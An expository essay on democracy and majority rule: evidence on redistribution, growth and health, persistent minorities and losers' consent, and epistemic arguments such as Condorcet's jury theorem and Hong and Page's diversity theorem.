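Each person likes a tax rate less the further it is from the rate they prefer, so by the median voter theorem 25% beats any other rate in a majority vote. Three people gain from this tax and two lose, and total income falls by 6.25 thousand. The tax therefore lowers social welfare if utility is proportional to income. But if utility is the square root of income, as it might be when a dollar matters more to the poor, the sum of utilities rises from 29.4 to 29.9.

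The model predicts that extending the vote to poorer people raises taxes. If only the three richest people could vote, the median voter would earn 40 and choose no tax. Letting the other two vote raises the rate to 25%. The model also predicts more redistribution when incomes are more unequal. If the richest person earned 150 instead of 100, the mean would be 50, and the person earning 30 would prefer a tax of 40%.

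Taxes in the laboratory followed the model closely, but results outside it fit the model less well. In Brazil, spending shifted towards a service that poorer people use, but the total budget did not clearly grow. Fujiwara points out that Brazilian states have little power to redistribute directly, because the federal government sets income taxes and runs most income transfers.

Cross-country studies disagree about democracy's effects. Fujiwara describes some that found democratisation raises government spending, while Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin argued in 2004 that democracies and autocracies have similar policies. In a 2015 review with new estimates, Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson found that democratisation increased tax revenue as a share of national income but had no robust effect on inequality.

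Taxes can rise without changing inequality if the money does not go mainly to the poor. A middle-class majority may spend it on itself, or the rich may keep enough influence to protect their position after they lose formal control. Democratisation can also open trades and professions that a ruling group had closed, which helps many people but may widen the gaps between them. The Meltzer-Richard model excludes these possibilities because its government can only tax at a single rate and share the money equally. The evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that votes affect budgets than to the model's prediction about inequality.

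### Democracy and national income

Democracies are richer on average than other countries, but this does not show that democracy made them rich. Wealth may help a country become or remain democratic, and geography or history may affect both. Comparing a country with its own past removes influences that never change. But countries tend to democratise after their economies have shrunk, so a study that ignores the slump may confuse its after-effects with the effects of democracy.

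Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tried to deal with this using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Let yₜ be the logarithm of income per person in year t, and let Dₜ be 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 if it is not. Their main equation is

yₜ = βDₜ + γ₁yₜ₋₁ + γ₂yₜ₋₂ + γ₃yₜ₋₃ + γ₄yₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error.

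The four earlier years of income control for the slump, the country effect for fixed differences between countries, and the year effect for events that affect all countries.

They estimated that β, the immediate gain from becoming a democracy, is about 0.8%. The four γ's add up to 0.963, so most of each year's gain carries over to the next and the gains accumulate. The long-run effect is β/(1 − 0.963), or about 21%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 7% to 35%.

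This estimate assumes that countries that democratised would otherwise have grown like other countries with similar recent incomes and long-run levels of development that did not democratise. That would be false if, for example, people demanded democracy because they expected an economic recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also used regional waves of democratisation. When neighbouring countries with a similar political history become democratic, a country is more likely to follow, whatever its own economic prospects. This method gave an effect of about 25% over 25 years. The result would still be biased if something else that spread through the region, such as a trade boom, raised incomes at the same time, so Acemoglu and colleagues tried to adjust for such shocks.

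Re-estimates with other methods have mostly found a positive effect, though sometimes a smaller one. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, used the same data but let the effect of democracy vary by country, and found an average effect of about 10%. Eberhardt also found that removing only 3% to 7% of the observations could make the estimate based on regional waves statistically insignificant. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) obtained estimates close to the original ones, although one version was less statistically significant. Only 73 of the 148 countries in its sample moved into or out of democracy, so those 73 provide most of the information about democracy's effect.

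Other critics doubt that democracy caused the growth. *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* used a survey of 165 country experts to separate transitions linked to economic turmoil from the rest. Growth did not improve after transitions that had other causes, which suggests some of the apparent benefit is recovery from a crisis. The experts could have misclassified some transitions, however, especially if they knew how the economy did afterwards.

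Foreign policy is another possible explanation for the growth. Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth* argues that powerful democracies favoured other democracies between 1960 and 2010, and that this produced the growth. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) supports part of this argument. It finds that the early gains after democratisation overlap with changes in a country's international alignment, but that a separate effect of democracy emerges more slowly. That timing would fit gradual improvements in schools, courts or investment.

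Adjusting fully for why countries democratise is also hard. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) finds that higher income predicts less democracy in poor countries and more in richer ones. An equation that gives past income the same role everywhere could miss this. The bias may go in either direction. *Democracy Doesn't Always Happen Overnight* concludes that studies underestimate the gains when they treat a transition in stages as a single event.

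Results for recent decades conflict more sharply. Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, estimated that democracy has reduced growth since 2000, and suggested that populist and protectionist governments weakened trade and investment. The estimates use several factors that predict how democratic a country is, on the assumption that enough of them affect growth only through democracy. *Democracy in Decline* instead found that income per person fell by about 1.5% on average, and by 4% to 6% after two decades, in countries that lost their democracy between 1999 and 2023. Both findings could be right if democracies' policies have slowed their growth and losing democracy also harms the economy.

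An average income gain of around 10% from democracy in the late twentieth century is plausible, but the evidence does not justify much confidence in the exact figure or that the gain continues today. Income is also an incomplete measure of welfare. Narita found that democracies had slower growth in life satisfaction, but also in carbon emissions. Stanford's Democracy Action Lab concluded in a review, *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), that democracies generally have no built-in growth advantage but tend to grow more steadily. Steadier growth improves welfare, even at the same average rate, when a bad year hurts people more than a good year helps them.

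### Democracy and survival

Health data come closer to measuring what happens to the worst off. In the data that Acemoglu and colleagues used, child mortality averaged 77 deaths per 1,000 births in non-democracies and 33 in democracies. But much of the gap may have nothing to do with political institutions, because average income per person was about four times as high in the democracies.

Masayuki Kudamatsu controlled for many of these differences in a 2012 study of sub-Saharan Africa by comparing babies born to the same mother before and after her country democratised. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 12% of its average level, after transitions that followed the Cold War. A mother's education and background cannot explain the fall unless they changed between births. Foreign aid or new medicines could still explain part of it if they reached democratising countries sooner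 than others.

This result fits the American and Brazilian evidence that public health improves when governments need the votes of people who depend on it. Average income can fail to reflect public health, because a country can grow richer without spending anything on clinics for the poor.

### Why democracy's benefits say little about adding up votes

When a country democratises, it usually changes much more than how it makes decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues say their democracy indicator captures competitive elections, limits on the executive, wider political participation and, to a lesser extent, civil rights. These tend to improve together, so the estimate reflects their combined effect.

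Elections can make a country better off even if voters can only recognize large-scale theft and remove the thief, and choose no better than a coin toss on every other question. Suppose that a ruler whom nobody can remove steals 10% of national income, while an elected leader who fears defeat steals only 2%. Under the elected leader, citizens keep 98% of their income instead of 90%, a gain of about 9%. A free press can produce similar benefits by exposing failures, and a peaceful way to change governments can prevent civil war even if the new government's policies are no better.

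Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2023), in *How does democracy cause growth?*, tried to separate the effects of democracy's component institutions. They found that freedom of expression, clean elections and legislative limits on the executive contributed most to long-run growth. Of these three, only clean elections involve combining votes. *Safeguarding Economic Growth Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2025) attributes 83.3% of democracy's effect on output to the quality of institutions. The exact figure deserves less weight because it is difficult to rule out other influences on both institutions and output.

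The studies of suffrage and voting machines come closer to isolating the effect of votes. Brazil already had competitive elections and a free press when it introduced the machines, so a wider political transition is unlikely to explain the policy change. But the Brazilian study compares an electorate in which many votes went uncounted with one in which more were counted, not majority rule with another way of aggregating votes. Cross-country studies don't make that comparison either, because the democracies in them use many different electoral systems.

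### A randomised test of direct votes

In an experiment published in 2010, the economist Benjamin Olken changed how 49 Indonesian villages chose local development projects, such as roads or wells, while leaving the surrounding institutions alone. He randomly assigned some villages to decide by plebiscite, in which residents voted directly, and the others to use the existing system of meetings attended by representatives. Because the assignment was random, outcomes in the villages with meetings are a guide to what would probably have happened in the others without a direct vote.

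Villagers who could vote directly were much more satisfied with the programme. They also knew more about the projects, expected greater benefits from them and were more willing to contribute. But the two procedures led to fairly similar projects. The clearest difference was that projects proposed by women appeared to go to poorer areas under plebiscites.

The experiment covered only 49 villages, so it could have missed moderate differences in which projects won. Villagers also reported their own satisfaction to interviewers, and they may have spoken well of a project because they helped choose it. Their satisfaction is still a benefit, and their willingness to contribute may help the project succeed. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment, a fine increased cooperation more when the group had voted for it. But since the projects were so similar, most of the extra satisfaction probably came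 from taking part in the decision rather than from a better use of the money.

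## Records of who wins, who loses and who accepts the result

People who vote every time and always lose may be less satisfied than Olken's villagers were, but average satisfaction and total welfare don't show how many such people there are.

Suppose that 100 people vote on ten issues, and everyone has a stake of 1 in each. If the same sixty people outvote the same forty every time, each member of the majority wins ten times and each member of the minority never wins. If a different sixty people form the majority on each issue, everyone wins about six times. The total is 600 wins in both cases.

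If the fixed minority instead decides four of the ten issues, each of those decisions gives forty people a win and takes one from sixty, so the average number of wins per person falls from 6 to 5.2. But total welfare rises if each person's welfare is the square root of their number of wins, because the first few wins then matter most.

| Arrangement | Wins per majority member | Wins per minority member | Average wins | Sum of square roots |
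|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocs | 10 | 0 | 6 | 190 |
| Crossing alliances | 6 | 6 | 6 | 245 |
| Fixed blocs, minority decides four | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 227 |

Defenders of majority rule often say that losses even out over time, which requires coalitions to shift. If each person had an independent 60% chance of winning each of ten votes, only about one in 18 would win three or fewer, and about one in 10,000 would lose all ten. If the same 60% of people won every vote, the other 40% would lose all ten, and they would go on losing however many issues were added.

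### Votes for losing candidates

Hajnal (2009), in *Who Loses in American Democracy?*, used national exit polls and a sample of mayoral elections to count how many voters from each group had chosen a losing candidate. Black voters were consistently the most likely to lose. According to a summary of the results in Good Authority's *African American Voters as Superlosers* (2009), 41% of Black voters were "superlosers", who backed the losing candidates for president, Congress and governor in the same year, compared with 14% of Asian American voters, 9% of white voters and 4% of Latino voters. For comparison, someone with an even chance in each of three independent contests would lose all three 12.5% of the time.

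Party explains part of the gap, since most Black voters are Democrats and 24% of Democrats were superlosers. But wide gaps remained after Hajnal adjusted for party, ideology and other characteristics. Hajnal attributes them to winner-take-all elections, the unity of Black voters and their unusually sharp disagreement with white voters. Black voters did best in elections to the House of Representatives, probably because some district boundaries group many of them together.

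A group can vote as a bloc without being a persistent minority. According to the Ash Center's *2024 Exit Poll Data Webinar Slides* (2024), between 85% and 95% of Black voters supported the Democratic candidate in each presidential election from 2004 to 2024. That candidate won three of the six. Black voters' record of wins and losses depended on whether enough other voters joined them.

Latino voters have been less attached to one party. The Democratic lead among them fell from 33 percentage points in 2020 to 8 in 2024 (Good Morning America, 2024). Their weaker attachment may give them more influence than a group of the same size whose votes are predictable. The political scientist Paul Frymer argued in 1999 that neither party has much reason to compete for voters who are clearly aligned with one of them.

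Voters who back the losing candidate also don't necessarily lose on policy. That candidate might have disappointed them in office, and the winner may adopt policies they wanted.

### California's ballot propositions

Ballot propositions avoid this problem because people vote on the laws themselves. Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, used 17 exit polls to study 51 California propositions from 1978 to 2000. Whites were about 68% of the state's voters at the end of this period, enough to win every time if they voted together. The table shows the estimated chance of being on the winning side for voters who differed in race but were otherwise alike.

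| Propositions | White | Black | Latino | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| On the issues minority voters called most important | 59% | 59% | 52% | 59% |
| Directly targeting minorities | 71% | 64% | 40% | 56% |

The winning side of a two-way vote always contains more than half of the voters, so the average voter must win more than half the time. Hajnal and colleagues emphasise that most voters in every group won more often than they lost, but for this reason their finding is limited evidence of fairness. The differences between groups are more informative, and across all propositions they were small. Before adjustment for other characteristics, white voters won 61% of the time and each of the other groups won 56%.

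The gaps were much larger on propositions that targeted minorities, such as those on immigrants' access to services, affirmative action and bilingual education. Hajnal and colleagues identified eight such propositions among 128 measures since 1970 and had full data on six. Proposition 187, which denied most public services to undocumented immigrants, passed with support from 63% of white voters but only 23% of Latino voters. Proposition 209, which ended affirmative action in public education, hiring and contracting, passed with support from 59% of white voters and about 25% of Black and Latino voters.

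White voters usually disagreed among themselves on the other propositions, so they did not dominate the results. On the average proposition, they split 61 to 39. If they are 68% of the electorate, the 39% side wins when about three quarters of all other voters join it. The groups also tended to want similar things. Support among white voters differed by an average of 13 percentage points from support among Black voters, 10 points from Latino voters and 9 points from Asian American voters, compared with 26 points between liberals and conservatives.

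These records give every proposition equal weight. A family that loses access to public services in one vote may lose more than it gains from winning ten votes about bonds, so a small gap in wins could hide a large gap in welfare. But voters who lose don't always end up living under the law they opposed. Courts later overturned Proposition 187, for example. The study also can't be used to identify bills that legislators passed or dropped because they expected a proposition on the same subject.

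### National policy and party control

*Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking* (Markarian, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 520,000 Americans with what happened to 134 prominent federal proposals between 2006 and 2022. It counted a person as winning if a proposal they supported became law or one they opposed failed. White Americans won 49.6% of the time, and the rates for other racial groups were not significantly different.

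Despite this near-equality overall, the gaps between groups changed greatly with the party in power. When Republicans controlled the government, Black Americans lost 7 to 9 percentage points more often than white Americans, and Latinos and Asian Americans lost 4 to 7 points more often. Under Democratic presidents, Black Americans won about 4 points more often than white Americans, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. White Americans won equally often whichever party governed.

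Losses evened out in this period largely because the parties alternated in power. Markarian explains to Grossmann (2026) in *Which groups win policy under each party?* that Democrats held the presidency and the Senate for more of these years than Republicans did. A group that does 4 points better than others under one party and 8 points worse under the other does equally well overall only if the first party governs two thirds of the time.

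Many of the racial gaps under Republican control disappear when people are compared with others in the same party, so the gaps partly reflect differences between the parties' supporters. Markarian and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that race doesn't matter, since people may choose a party because it represents their racial group better.

Senators' votes matched Black constituents' views less well in states with larger Black populations, although a larger minority might be expected to be harder to ignore. The pattern reversed when the analysis controlled for racial resentment among white residents, which suggests that other voters tend to be more hostile where Black populations are larger. In House districts, Black and Latino constituents were better represented only when they made up close to half of the population or more.

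The survey covered only proposals that were already prominent in Congress, so it can't show whose concerns never became prominent there. Splitting the 134 proposals by party control also leaves few cases for each comparison.

### Whether policy follows the rich

In the Meltzer-Richard model, the median earner decides how much to redistribute. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), found little sign of that influence in the United States. They examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They then estimated how adoption depended on support among people at the median income, support among people at the 90th percentile (about $146,000 per household in 2012 dollars) and the positions of organised interest groups.

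Support among median earners predicted adoption when analysed alone, but its effect was close to zero once the analysis included the other two influences. With the other influences held constant, a change that 20% of affluent people favoured had an 18% chance of adoption, and one that 80% favoured had a 45% chance. The chance stayed near 30% whether few or many median earners wanted the change.

Gilens and Page point out that ordinary citizens can get what they want without having any influence, because affluent people often want the same thing. Social welfare depends mostly on whether people get policies that are good for them, but political equality also depends on whether their support makes any difference. A group that gets its way only when richer people agree with it is poorly protected if the two groups start to disagree.

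Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the middle and the rich took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich were somewhat more successful when they wanted change. The government adopted 37% of the changes favoured by the rich but not the middle, and 26% of those favoured by the middle but not the rich.

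These results can come from the same data because the rich and the middle class can favour the same policies by different margins. Suppose that 80% of the rich and 60% of the middle class favour one bill, while 60% of the rich and 80% of the middle class favour another. If the first passes and the second fails, a regression will attribute the outcomes to the rich, even though majorities of both groups wanted both bills. Branham and colleagues found that Gilens and Page's result came mainly from cases like this, in which the two majorities agreed but differed in size. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, similarly found that policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent.

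The median voter theorem predicts that the middle should win almost every disagreement, so a near-even split still does not fit it. The poor did worse than either group. Branham and colleagues found that 38% of proposals passed when only the rich were in favour, 19% when only the poor were, and 24% when majorities of all three income groups were opposed. The poor alone favoured only 70 proposals, so the 19% figure is uncertain, but there is no sign that their support helped.

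Wins for the rich did not always move policy to the right. For example, the rich supported wider access to the abortion pill when a majority of the middle opposed it. But among the disagreements that Branham and colleagues could classify, the rich got 15 conservative policies that the middle opposed, while the middle got none that the rich opposed.

Unequal influence also exists outside the United States. In Germany, where private money plays a smaller role in campaigns, Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer found in *Not Just Money* (2021) that policy was linked to the opinions of the rich but had no link, or even a negative one, to those of the poor. Wouter Schakel (2021) found that Dutch policy responded much more to people with high incomes than to others. McElwee's *Politicians Respond Overwhelmingly to the Rich* cites an estimate by Larry Bartels that unequal responsiveness reduces social spending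 per person by 28% on average, and by about 40% in the United States. The estimate depends on a prediction of what governments would spend if they weighted everyone's views equally.

The middle class has a larger role in research on who gains from taxes and benefits than in research on what people tell pollsters. Research on who gains finds that fiscal policy in advanced democracies largely reflects middle-class economic interests and that this has changed little as incomes have become more unequal. The two kinds of research measure different things, since a middle-class household may benefit from a pension system whether or not politicians followed its opinion in designing it.

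More recent American data also show less advantage for the rich. Markarian told Grossmann that people earning over $150,000 did not win much more often than others overall between 2006 and 2022, though they did better under Republican governments. Politics may have changed since Gilens and Page's period, or the results may differ because the studies covered different proposals. The evidence as a whole doesn't support the claim that the rich always win, but in most of these studies the poor have the least influence.

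### Whether losers accept the result

Someone who loses a vote has a reason to accept the result if they have a fair chance of winning later. In *Who Loses in American Democracy*, Spence applies this idea to Hajnal's figures, arguing that most losers come back to "fight another day" because they could win next time, but that African Americans have less reason to think they could.

Political scientists call acceptance of defeat "losers' consent". They usually measure it by asking people how satisfied they are with the way democracy works. People who voted for the losing side are typically less satisfied than people who voted for the winners. The book *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson and colleagues, reports that repeated losses lower satisfaction further.

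The gap also depends on institutions. In 1997, Anderson and Christine Guillory compared eleven European democracies. In countries where parties share power, for example through proportional representation and coalition governments, losers were more satisfied and winners less satisfied than in countries where one party can govern alone. Sharing power therefore narrowed the gap, but the winners gave up something for the losers' gain, much as in the example where the minority decides four issues. With only eleven countries, however, other national differences could account for part of the pattern.

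In recent American elections, voters on the losing side have accepted some defeats much more readily than others. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, only 21% of Donald Trump's voters said that the 2020 election, which he lost, was run well across the country. After he won in 2024, 93% said this of the new election. Among supporters of the Democratic candidate, the share fell from 94% in 2020 to 84% in 2024. Both groups were more positive when their candidate won, but the losing side in 2024 was four times as likely to say the election was run well as the losing side in 2020. The candidates' statements probably explain much of this difference, since Trump claimed that fraud had decided the 2020 election and Kamala Harris conceded in 2024.

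In California, a group's support for ballot propositions did not closely follow how often it won. By 1997, Latino voters had lost on both Proposition 187 and Proposition 209, yet Hajnal and colleagues report that 73% of them thought propositions were good for the state, the same share as white voters. Only 57% of Black voters agreed, although they had won almost as often as white voters. Black voters had been the least positive group since at least 1979, so their view may reflect longer experience of government, or losses that mattered more to them than a count of wins can show.

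Surveys of satisfaction do not measure whether people obey, since a voter may intensely dislike a result and still pay the resulting tax. In the laboratory, where researchers could observe behaviour, cooperation depended on whether a group had accepted or rejected a rule.

### Christiano's argument about the duty to obey

Whether losers should accept a decision is a separate question from whether they do. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people normally have a duty to obey democratic decisions even when they disagree with them. He reasons that people differ about what justice requires, and that everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and experience. Giving each person an equal say treats them as equals in a way everyone can see. In his view, someone who ignores the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's.

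This reasoning doesn't hold for a persistent minority. Its members can vote, but their votes don't let them correct the majority's biases or shape the society they live in. Everyone can see that decisions keep going against their interests, so the procedure no longer publicly treats them as equals. Christiano concludes that this weakens the authority of democratic decisions over the minority but gives members of the majority no excuse to disobey.

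This can happen even when the majority means well. It may try to treat an indigenous people well, for instance, but rely on its own idea of good schooling or land use, so that the minority lives under someone else's view of its interests. Christiano therefore distinguishes persistent minorities from majority tyranny, in which a majority uses its power to treat others badly.

Some groups lose repeatedly because almost everyone has good reason to reject what they want. A small party that wants to take the vote away from women has no complaint just because it never wins. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger if it applies only to groups that keep losing on their basic interests, not to every group with unpopular opinions. That narrower version is harder to apply, because voting records do not show which losses concern basic interests.

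It is also unclear how much a group must lose before its duty to obey weakens. The forty people in the example always lose, but few groups in the American records do. Black Americans often vote for losing candidates, but they also belong to a coalition that regularly wins the presidency, and they got their way on federal policy about half the time. If the duty weakens gradually as a group loses more often, theirs may be somewhat weaker, especially where one party governs for a long time. If it weakens only when a group always loses, the argument will rarely apply.

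### What each remedy costs and protects

The four main remedies for persistent losses are compensation, power sharing, rights and decentralisation. The example of the two blocs helps to compare them.

With compensation, the majority still decides all ten issues but pays the minority for its losses. If each member of the majority gives up 4 of their 10 units, each member of the minority receives 6, so everyone ends up with 6 and the total stays at 600. This protects the minority's standard of living without reducing the total, as long as little is wasted in making the payments. But someone has to estimate the losses, and the majority has to agree to pay. Money is also a poor substitute for some losses, such as losing the right to use one's language in school, and compensation does not answer Christiano's objection that the minority has no effective say.

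Power sharing gives the minority a say, but in the example, letting it decide four issues reduces the total by 80 units. The loss is smaller if these are the issues the minority cares about most, which is the aim of storable votes, and it disappears once the minority's stakes are more than one and a half times the majority's. Votes in proportion to stakes would give the minority only the decisions in which it had the larger total stake. A veto is a cruder form of power sharing. It lets a minority block changes it fears but not make changes it needs, and it allows a small group to block decisions that would benefit almost everyone.

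Seats in a legislature give a minority less power than they appear to. If the forty people in the example elect four of ten councillors and everyone votes with their bloc, they still lose every vote by six to four. Seats help when councillors' alliances shift, so a minority may need allies as much as its own representatives. The American Prospect (2004) argued that in much of the South, concentrating Black voters in certain districts had increased the number of Black officials but reduced the number of their political allies, leaving Black interests less well represented overall. *Redistricting and Representation* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) likewise describes persistent trade-offs in research on racial redistricting.

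Having no seats can be worse for a minority, and majorities have sometimes chosen voting rules to bring this about. Trebbi, Aghion and Alesina (2008), in *Electoral Rules and Minority Representation in U.S. Cities*, studied how cities reacted when the Voting Rights Act was about to bring in more Black voters. Where the Black minority was relatively small, white majorities adopted citywide elections, which allowed them to win every council seat. Hajnal and Trounstine found that low turnout in city elections also substantially reduced the number of Latino and Asian American councillors and mayors. Encouraging people to vote preserves formal equality, but it can't protect a group that would still be outnumbered at full turnout.

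Rights take some decisions away from the majority. Suppose one of the ten votes would give each member of the majority 1 unit but take 20 from each member of the minority. A right that blocks the proposal prevents a loss of 800 units and forgoes a gain of 60. Rights are therefore most valuable against rare but severe losses, such as those from the California propositions that targeted minorities. They do not help a minority win ordinary votes about roads or taxes. Judges or other officials must also interpret them, and can make mistakes that voters find hard to correct.

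Decentralisation can avoid the conflict. If the two blocs live in different places and each decides the same four of the ten issues for itself, the majority still wins all ten and the minority wins four, which raises the total from 600 to 760. This works for matters such as schools or parks, where one area's choice has little effect on the other. It is less suitable for pollution that crosses boundaries, or for taxes if rich areas can keep their revenue from poor ones. It also does little for a minority scattered among the majority, and it can create new persistent minorities. If eight members of the larger bloc live in the smaller bloc's area, they will lose every local vote.

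## Philosophical arguments for trusting or distrusting majorities

Christiano asks losers to accept a decision because the vote treated everyone as an equal. The epistemic case for democracy gives them another reason, which is that democratic decisions tend to be right. In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on how people vote.
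2. Votes express people's judgements about which option meets that standard.
3. Combining those judgements finds the better option more reliably than the alternatives do.
4. This reliability gives people a reason to use democratic procedures and to accept the results.

The philosopher Joshua Cohen made the best-known modern version of the case in 1986, in reply to Riker's claim that votes cannot reveal a popular will. His version includes the first two premises and adds that people should treat others' opinions as evidence and revise their own judgements accordingly.

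### Rousseau's general will

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that laws should express the general will, which aims at the good that all citizens share. He thought that citizens who vote on a law give their opinion about what the general will is, and that under the right conditions the majority would be correct. In 1988 the political scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld proposed that Condorcet's jury theorem could explain why.

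Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, debated how far this reading works. Rousseau feared factions, and Grofman and Feld thought factions were dangerous because they reduce the effective number of voters. If five members of a nine-member assembly always vote with the majority among themselves, those five decide every vote. When each member has a 60% chance of being right, this lowers the assembly's accuracy from 73% to 68%. If a smaller clique controls the five in the same way, and a still smaller one controls that clique, accuracy can fall to 60%, the same as one member's.

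Estlund replied that factions do more basic harm, because their members ask what is good for the faction while other voters ask what is good for everyone. Adding up answers to different questions doesn't pool voters' knowledge, so the second premise fails however many people vote.

Waldron questioned the third premise. The jury theorem counts against majorities if voters are usually wrong, and both Condorcet and Rousseau thought they often would be. Condorcet expected large assemblies to contain much ignorance and prejudice. He wanted an uneducated public only to choose better-informed representatives or to vote on matters such as security and property, where personal interest would inform everyone well enough. Rousseau wrote of the general will that "the judgment which guides it is not always enlightened".

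Waldron hoped that discussion would make voters more competent. He argued that discussion leaves their votes independent as long as people vote for reasons they have accepted, and not because of how someone else is voting. That conclusion seems hasty, because people who accept the same misleading argument will still make the same mistake.

Estlund also raised a problem for the first premise. If the common good is itself some combination of individual rankings, then Arrow's theorem applies to it as well as to votes, and there may be no best option to find. Grofman and Feld answered that when people judge the same thing, larger differences in value should produce larger majorities, and that majorities with this pattern cannot form a cycle. Their reply explains how votes can be consistent, but not what makes an option best. If utilities are comparable between people, the best option can be defined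 more directly as the one with the largest sum of utilities.

### Whether political questions have correct answers

Some critics reject the first premise. According to Landemore's *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2009), even Duncan Black, who rediscovered the jury theorem, doubted that the probability of a voter's opinion being correct had any definite meaning.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, replies that the argument requires truth only in a very modest sense. Anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust thinks it is true that it is unjust, and so accepts that at least one political question has a correct answer, which a majority could get wrong. They don't need a theory of what makes the answer true, or a way to prove it to others. This is a good reply to anyone who believes a majority has ever made an unjust decision, though it doesn't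 show that every question on a ballot has a correct answer.

Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, objects mainly to the second premise. Voters are asked which candidate or measure they want, not which would leave the population best off, and they may sincerely want a candidate to win for unrelated reasons, such as frustrating a rival party. For Horn, a vote is correct if it records what the voter wants, and an election result is correct if a fair procedure treated votes equally and officials counted them accurately.

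Horn argues that epistemic theories neglect self-government because they allow even a unanimous electorate to be wrong, which makes what citizens want secondary. These theories also make support for democracy depend on its accuracy. If someone refuted the jury theorems, people who valued elections only for finding the truth would have no reason left to resist rule by experts.

Horn is right that in many votes, people report what they want. But a standard can depend on what people want and still be independent of how they vote. Horn discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between questions whose right answer depends on the community's preferences, such as whether to build a sports centre or a road, and questions whose right answer does not, such as whether to use capital punishment. Total welfare can serve as a standard for the first kind.

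In the example with stakes of 1 and 10, A's win is correct by Horn's test because the votes were counted accurately. But if the stakes reflect how much people want each option, the count left out most of what they wanted. Voters also don't always answer the question Horn thinks they are being asked. Kendall and Matsusaka found that beliefs about the common good affected votes on California propositions.

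### Landemore's case for including everyone

In *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2009) defends a strong version of the third premise, arguing that inclusive discussion followed by majority rule will generally find better answers than any small group of experts would. In her account, a group's intelligence depends on both its members' ability and their cognitive diversity, meaning the differences in how they see a problem, look for solutions and predict results. Diversity matters as much as ability when people vote and more when they solve problems together. She argues that the simplest way to increase diversity is to include more people, even if their average ability is lower.

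The film *12 Angry Men* illustrates the discussion stage. Most of the jurors begin with the wrong verdict, but one knows how people use a switchblade, and his knowledge changes how they all understand the murder. Millions of people can't hold a discussion like that, so they need representatives. Landemore thinks choosing them by lot would preserve more diversity than electing them, although it may not be practical.

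At the voting stage, diversity helps if people make different mistakes. Suppose three people are each right two thirds of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 67% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it is right 74% of the time. If each person is wrong in a different third of cases, the other two outvote whoever is wrong, and the majority is always right.

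This last benefit shrinks as the group grows, because the votes of many people cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. The variance of the share of correct votes can't be negative, so the average correlation between the votes of n equally competent people can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). That limit is −0.5 for three people, as in the case where they never err together, but only −0.001 for 1,001. Landemore acknowledges that people judge candidates on a limited number of considerations, so many voters in a large crowd will rely on the same ones, and that shared prejudices can still mislead a majority. The argument from diversity therefore supports a varied committee more strongly than an electorate of millions.

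Including more people can also make a group less accurate. In an example from Grofman and Feld, three members of a nine-person group are each right 90% of the time and the other six are each right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote of all nine is right 91% of the time, while a majority vote of the three best members is right 97% of the time. Landemore's conclusion therefore holds only if experts think alike, nobody can reliably identify them, or the larger group is big and independent enough to make up for its weaker members.

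### The theorem that diversity trumps ability

For the discussion stage, Landemore relies on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". In the theorem, a group searches a finite set of solutions for the best one. Each problem solver is a rule that starts from any solution and returns one at least as good, and using the same rule twice in a row brings no further improvement. Members of the group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

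The mathematician Abigail Thompson sets out the theorem's other assumptions in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*:

1. Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
2. For every solution except the best, at least one solver would move on from it.
3. One solver has a higher average result than any other.

Suppose someone draws a large pool of solvers at random, with repeats allowed. Hong and Page concluded that, for some group size, a randomly drawn group will do better than an equally large group of the best individual solvers in the pool.

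This example has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two kinds of solver. The table gives the value each kind of solver reaches from each starting point.

| | Start at 1 | Start at 2 | Start at 3 | Start at 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |
| P and Q in turn | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

P is the better solver but gets stuck at 3. If someone picks ten solvers at random, with P and Q equally likely each time, the chance of getting at least one of each is 99.8%, and a group with both always finds the best solution. If someone instead draws a thousand solvers and keeps the ten with the highest individual averages, all ten will almost certainly be copies of P, and they will all get stuck at 3.

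Thompson objects that the theorem contains little more than this. Its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails. The random group wins because it is large enough to contain every kind of solver, while the group of experts consists of copies of the best one. An employer can't hire ten copies of the best applicant, and so can't use the theorem to decide whom to hire. Thompson also found an error in the theorem. Solvers might move back and forth forever between two equally good solutions, so the theorem also has to assume that no two solutions have the same value.

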